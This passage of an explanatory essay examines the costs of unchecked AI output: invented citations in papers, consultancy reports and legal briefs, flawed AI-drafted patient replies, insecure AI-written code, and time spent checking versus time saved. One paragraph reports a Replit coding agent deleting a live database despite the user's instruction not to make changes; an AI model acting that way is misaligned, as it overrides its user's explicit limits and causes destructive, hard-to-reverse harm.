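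Most of the 464 suspicious references did not meet the study's strict standard of proof. People misspelled titles and mixed up authors before language models existed, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) compares the share of references that match no known work before and after the models became available. If 2% failed to match before and 2.5% do now, the estimated effect of AI is half a percentage point. This keeps ordinary human mistakes out of the estimate, but it can't identify which references are invented, and it assumes that nothing else made references harder to match.

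In all these papers, someone should have looked up each reference, which software can do for most of them. In May 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. 404 Media reports that such evidence includes invented references and leftover comments from a model, such as a request to fill in a table with real numbers. arXiv's reasoning is that readers can't trust anything in such a paper. The experiments may still be sound, but readers usually can't repeat them to find out.

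A ban deters people only if they expect to be caught. Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban for authors submitting AI content but doubted that the site could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

### Reports that governments paid for

In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report, on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references. Deloitte kept its original recommendations in the corrected version and disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model.

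A larger contract in Canada had the same problem. Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to recruit and keep health workers. In November 2025, the local news site The Independent reported that the plan cited research papers that don't exist. Deloitte Canada stood by the plan's conclusions and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations.

Nobody at Deloitte seems to have looked up the references before delivery, and the clients didn't catch the errors before publication. The price of a contract, or the part refunded, is a poor measure of the damage. The client loses mainly time and credibility if the recommendations are sound, but following recommendations that rest on invented evidence could cost far more than the consultants' fee.

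*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or quasi-official documents.

### Messages to patients

Some American health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor then edits and sends. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this check in a simulation with 20 primary care doctors, planting errors in four of the drafts. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They knew it was a simulation, so they may have been less careful than with real patients, but they also had no waiting patients to hurry them.

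Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 made-up questions from cancer patients. Cancer doctors judged that, if nobody edited the drafts, 7.1% could cause severe harm and 0.6% could cause death, usually because the draft failed to recognise an emergency.

These are judgements about possible harm from a model that is now old. Neither study recorded an injury to a real patient, and neither shows how often current systems make such errors.

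### Code that nobody examined

Software failures are harder to trace to a missing review, because people also write faulty code and reviewers also miss faults. One of the clearer cases is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Its creator said he hadn't written any of the code. The security company Wiz soon found that anyone could read and change the site's database, which held about 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. A reviewer could have caught this by checking that the database's access rules were switched on. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's warning, so the case is an example of serious exposure but not of measured loss.

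An agent can also do damage directly. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database of business contacts after its user had told it not to make changes. The user restored the data. Blocking destructive commands or requiring a person to approve each one could have prevented the deletion, although people often approve such commands out of habit.

Defect rates are less alarming than these incidents. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, examined 470 public pull requests in 2025 and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI as in the others. It counted problems its own product flagged, not failures in use. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common without any sudden drop in quality, which is some evidence that unreviewed code doesn't routinely cause failures.

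### Who bears the loss

*Williams v. Honl* is unusual because the ruling records part of what a skipped check cost the opposing party. The opposing lawyer and her assistant spent about 23 hours on the faulty brief and its consequences, which cost their client $8,044.25. Only about 3.5 of those hours went to the court's questions and the request to replace the brief. They spent most of the rest writing a reply, which included searching for quotations that don't exist. They would have had to reply to an accurate brief too, but the replacement brief made their first reply useless.

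Lagesen ordered the lawyers who had filed the brief to pay this bill. She refused to dismiss the appeal because nothing suggested that their client had encouraged the use of invented law, but the client still had to wait for new briefs. In *Couvrette*, by contrast, the judge dismissed claims for which the plaintiff had sought $12 million. The judge found that the plaintiff shared responsibility because she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. The amount she lost is unknown, since no court will now decide what her claims were worth.

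The court is usually not compensated for its own time. In an earlier case, the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) pointed out that time spent on false citations is taken from people whose lawyers cited real law. Jefferson Public Radio (2026) reported that Lagesen has since told staff and judges to record how long they spend on fabricated authority. Until courts publish such records, the total time lost to other litigants is unknown.

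A court order doesn't guarantee that the right person pays. By June 2026, the lead lawyer in *Couvrette* hadn't paid the $15,500 fine. The New York judge ordered payment only after the lawyer gave his opponents the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

Outside court, people have fewer ways to recover a loss. A government can demand a refund under its contract, but a scientist who spends an afternoon looking for an invented paper can't claim compensation from anyone, and a colleague who fixes a bad summary usually works longer. A patient might sue a doctor, but would first have to discover that an error in the message caused the harm.

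### Hours spent checking and repairing

Each of these everyday losses is small, but together they could exceed all the court penalties combined. The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 survey of 1,150 American office workers by researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers. About 40% said that in the past month they had received AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't useful. They estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case. The survey relied on people's memories and on their guesses about which work was AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the total loss.

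Measured times are more reliable than people's own estimates. METR recorded 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. On those tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting AI output. They took 19% longer than without AI, even though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The experiment used tools from early 2025, and METR's later data suggest that newer tools probably speed programmers up. The result is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves or adds.

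In a study of real patient messages, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that doctors at a Californian health system spent about 22% longer reading when they had AI drafts. The time they took to reply didn't change. Their replies were about 18% longer, which may have helped patients but also gave them more to read.

The health system wants doctors to read drafts carefully, so the time they spend on this isn't waste in the same sense as the time a colleague spends on repairs. It still reduces what AI saves.

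### Counting only the errors that came to light

None of the catalogues shows how often unchecked output does harm. Charlotin says his list doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers have filed without checking an AI tool's work, or how many of those briefs were correct. The 587 American entries involving lawyers would mean that about 1.2% of such briefs led to a decision on the list if lawyers filed 50,000 of them, or about 0.01% if they filed five million.

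The number of errors is uncertain too. An invented case reaches the list only if a judge or an opponent notices it and the court writes about it, and some surely pass unnoticed. As more lawyers learn to look for invented cases, the list could grow even if the error rate stays the same. The increase from 712 to 2,184 entries therefore reflects more AI use, more detection and perhaps more carelessness, in unknown proportions.

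Catalogues also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone can show that a case doesn't exist, but it takes an expert to prove that a brief left out a decision that would have won the appeal. The same applies when a consultant cites real studies but draws the wrong conclusion. Invented citations dominate the records but may account for only a small part of the total damage.

The surveys of research papers avoid some of this because they give the number of papers examined. But they don't show which authors used AI or checked its output, so their rates aren't specific to unchecked work. The patient-message simulation shows how often doctors missed an error when a draft contained one, but not how often real drafts contain errors.

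### When the time saved is worth more

The benefits of using AI could outweigh the harm from unchecked errors even if those errors are common. The best evidence comes from studies that measured both the speed and the quality of the work. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own fields, such as drafting a press release. Those with access to ChatGPT took about 40% less time, or roughly ten minutes less per task, and evaluators who didn't know who had used it rated their work 18% higher. Many participants did little editing. But the tasks didn't depend much on precise facts, so there was less for a check to find than in a legal brief.

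Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and customers were friendlier and asked for a manager less often. These results would probably have been worse if bad suggestions had often reached customers. However, the agents could edit or ignore every suggestion, so the study is evidence only for AI with a person checking it.

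Suppose an AI draft saves its author ten minutes, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, and a bad one takes up two hours of a colleague's time, as in the BetterUp survey. Unchecked drafts then save time overall as long as fewer than one in 12 is bad. That seems achievable for routine emails and internal notes. But in *Williams v. Honl*, a single error in a brief took up 23 hours of the other side's time, as much as 138 of these drafts would save.

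These savings come from using AI, and a quick check preserves most of them. Reading the nine cases in the *Williams* brief would have taken three hours, at 20 minutes each. Looking up the 15 invented cases in *Couvrette* would have taken about 15 minutes.
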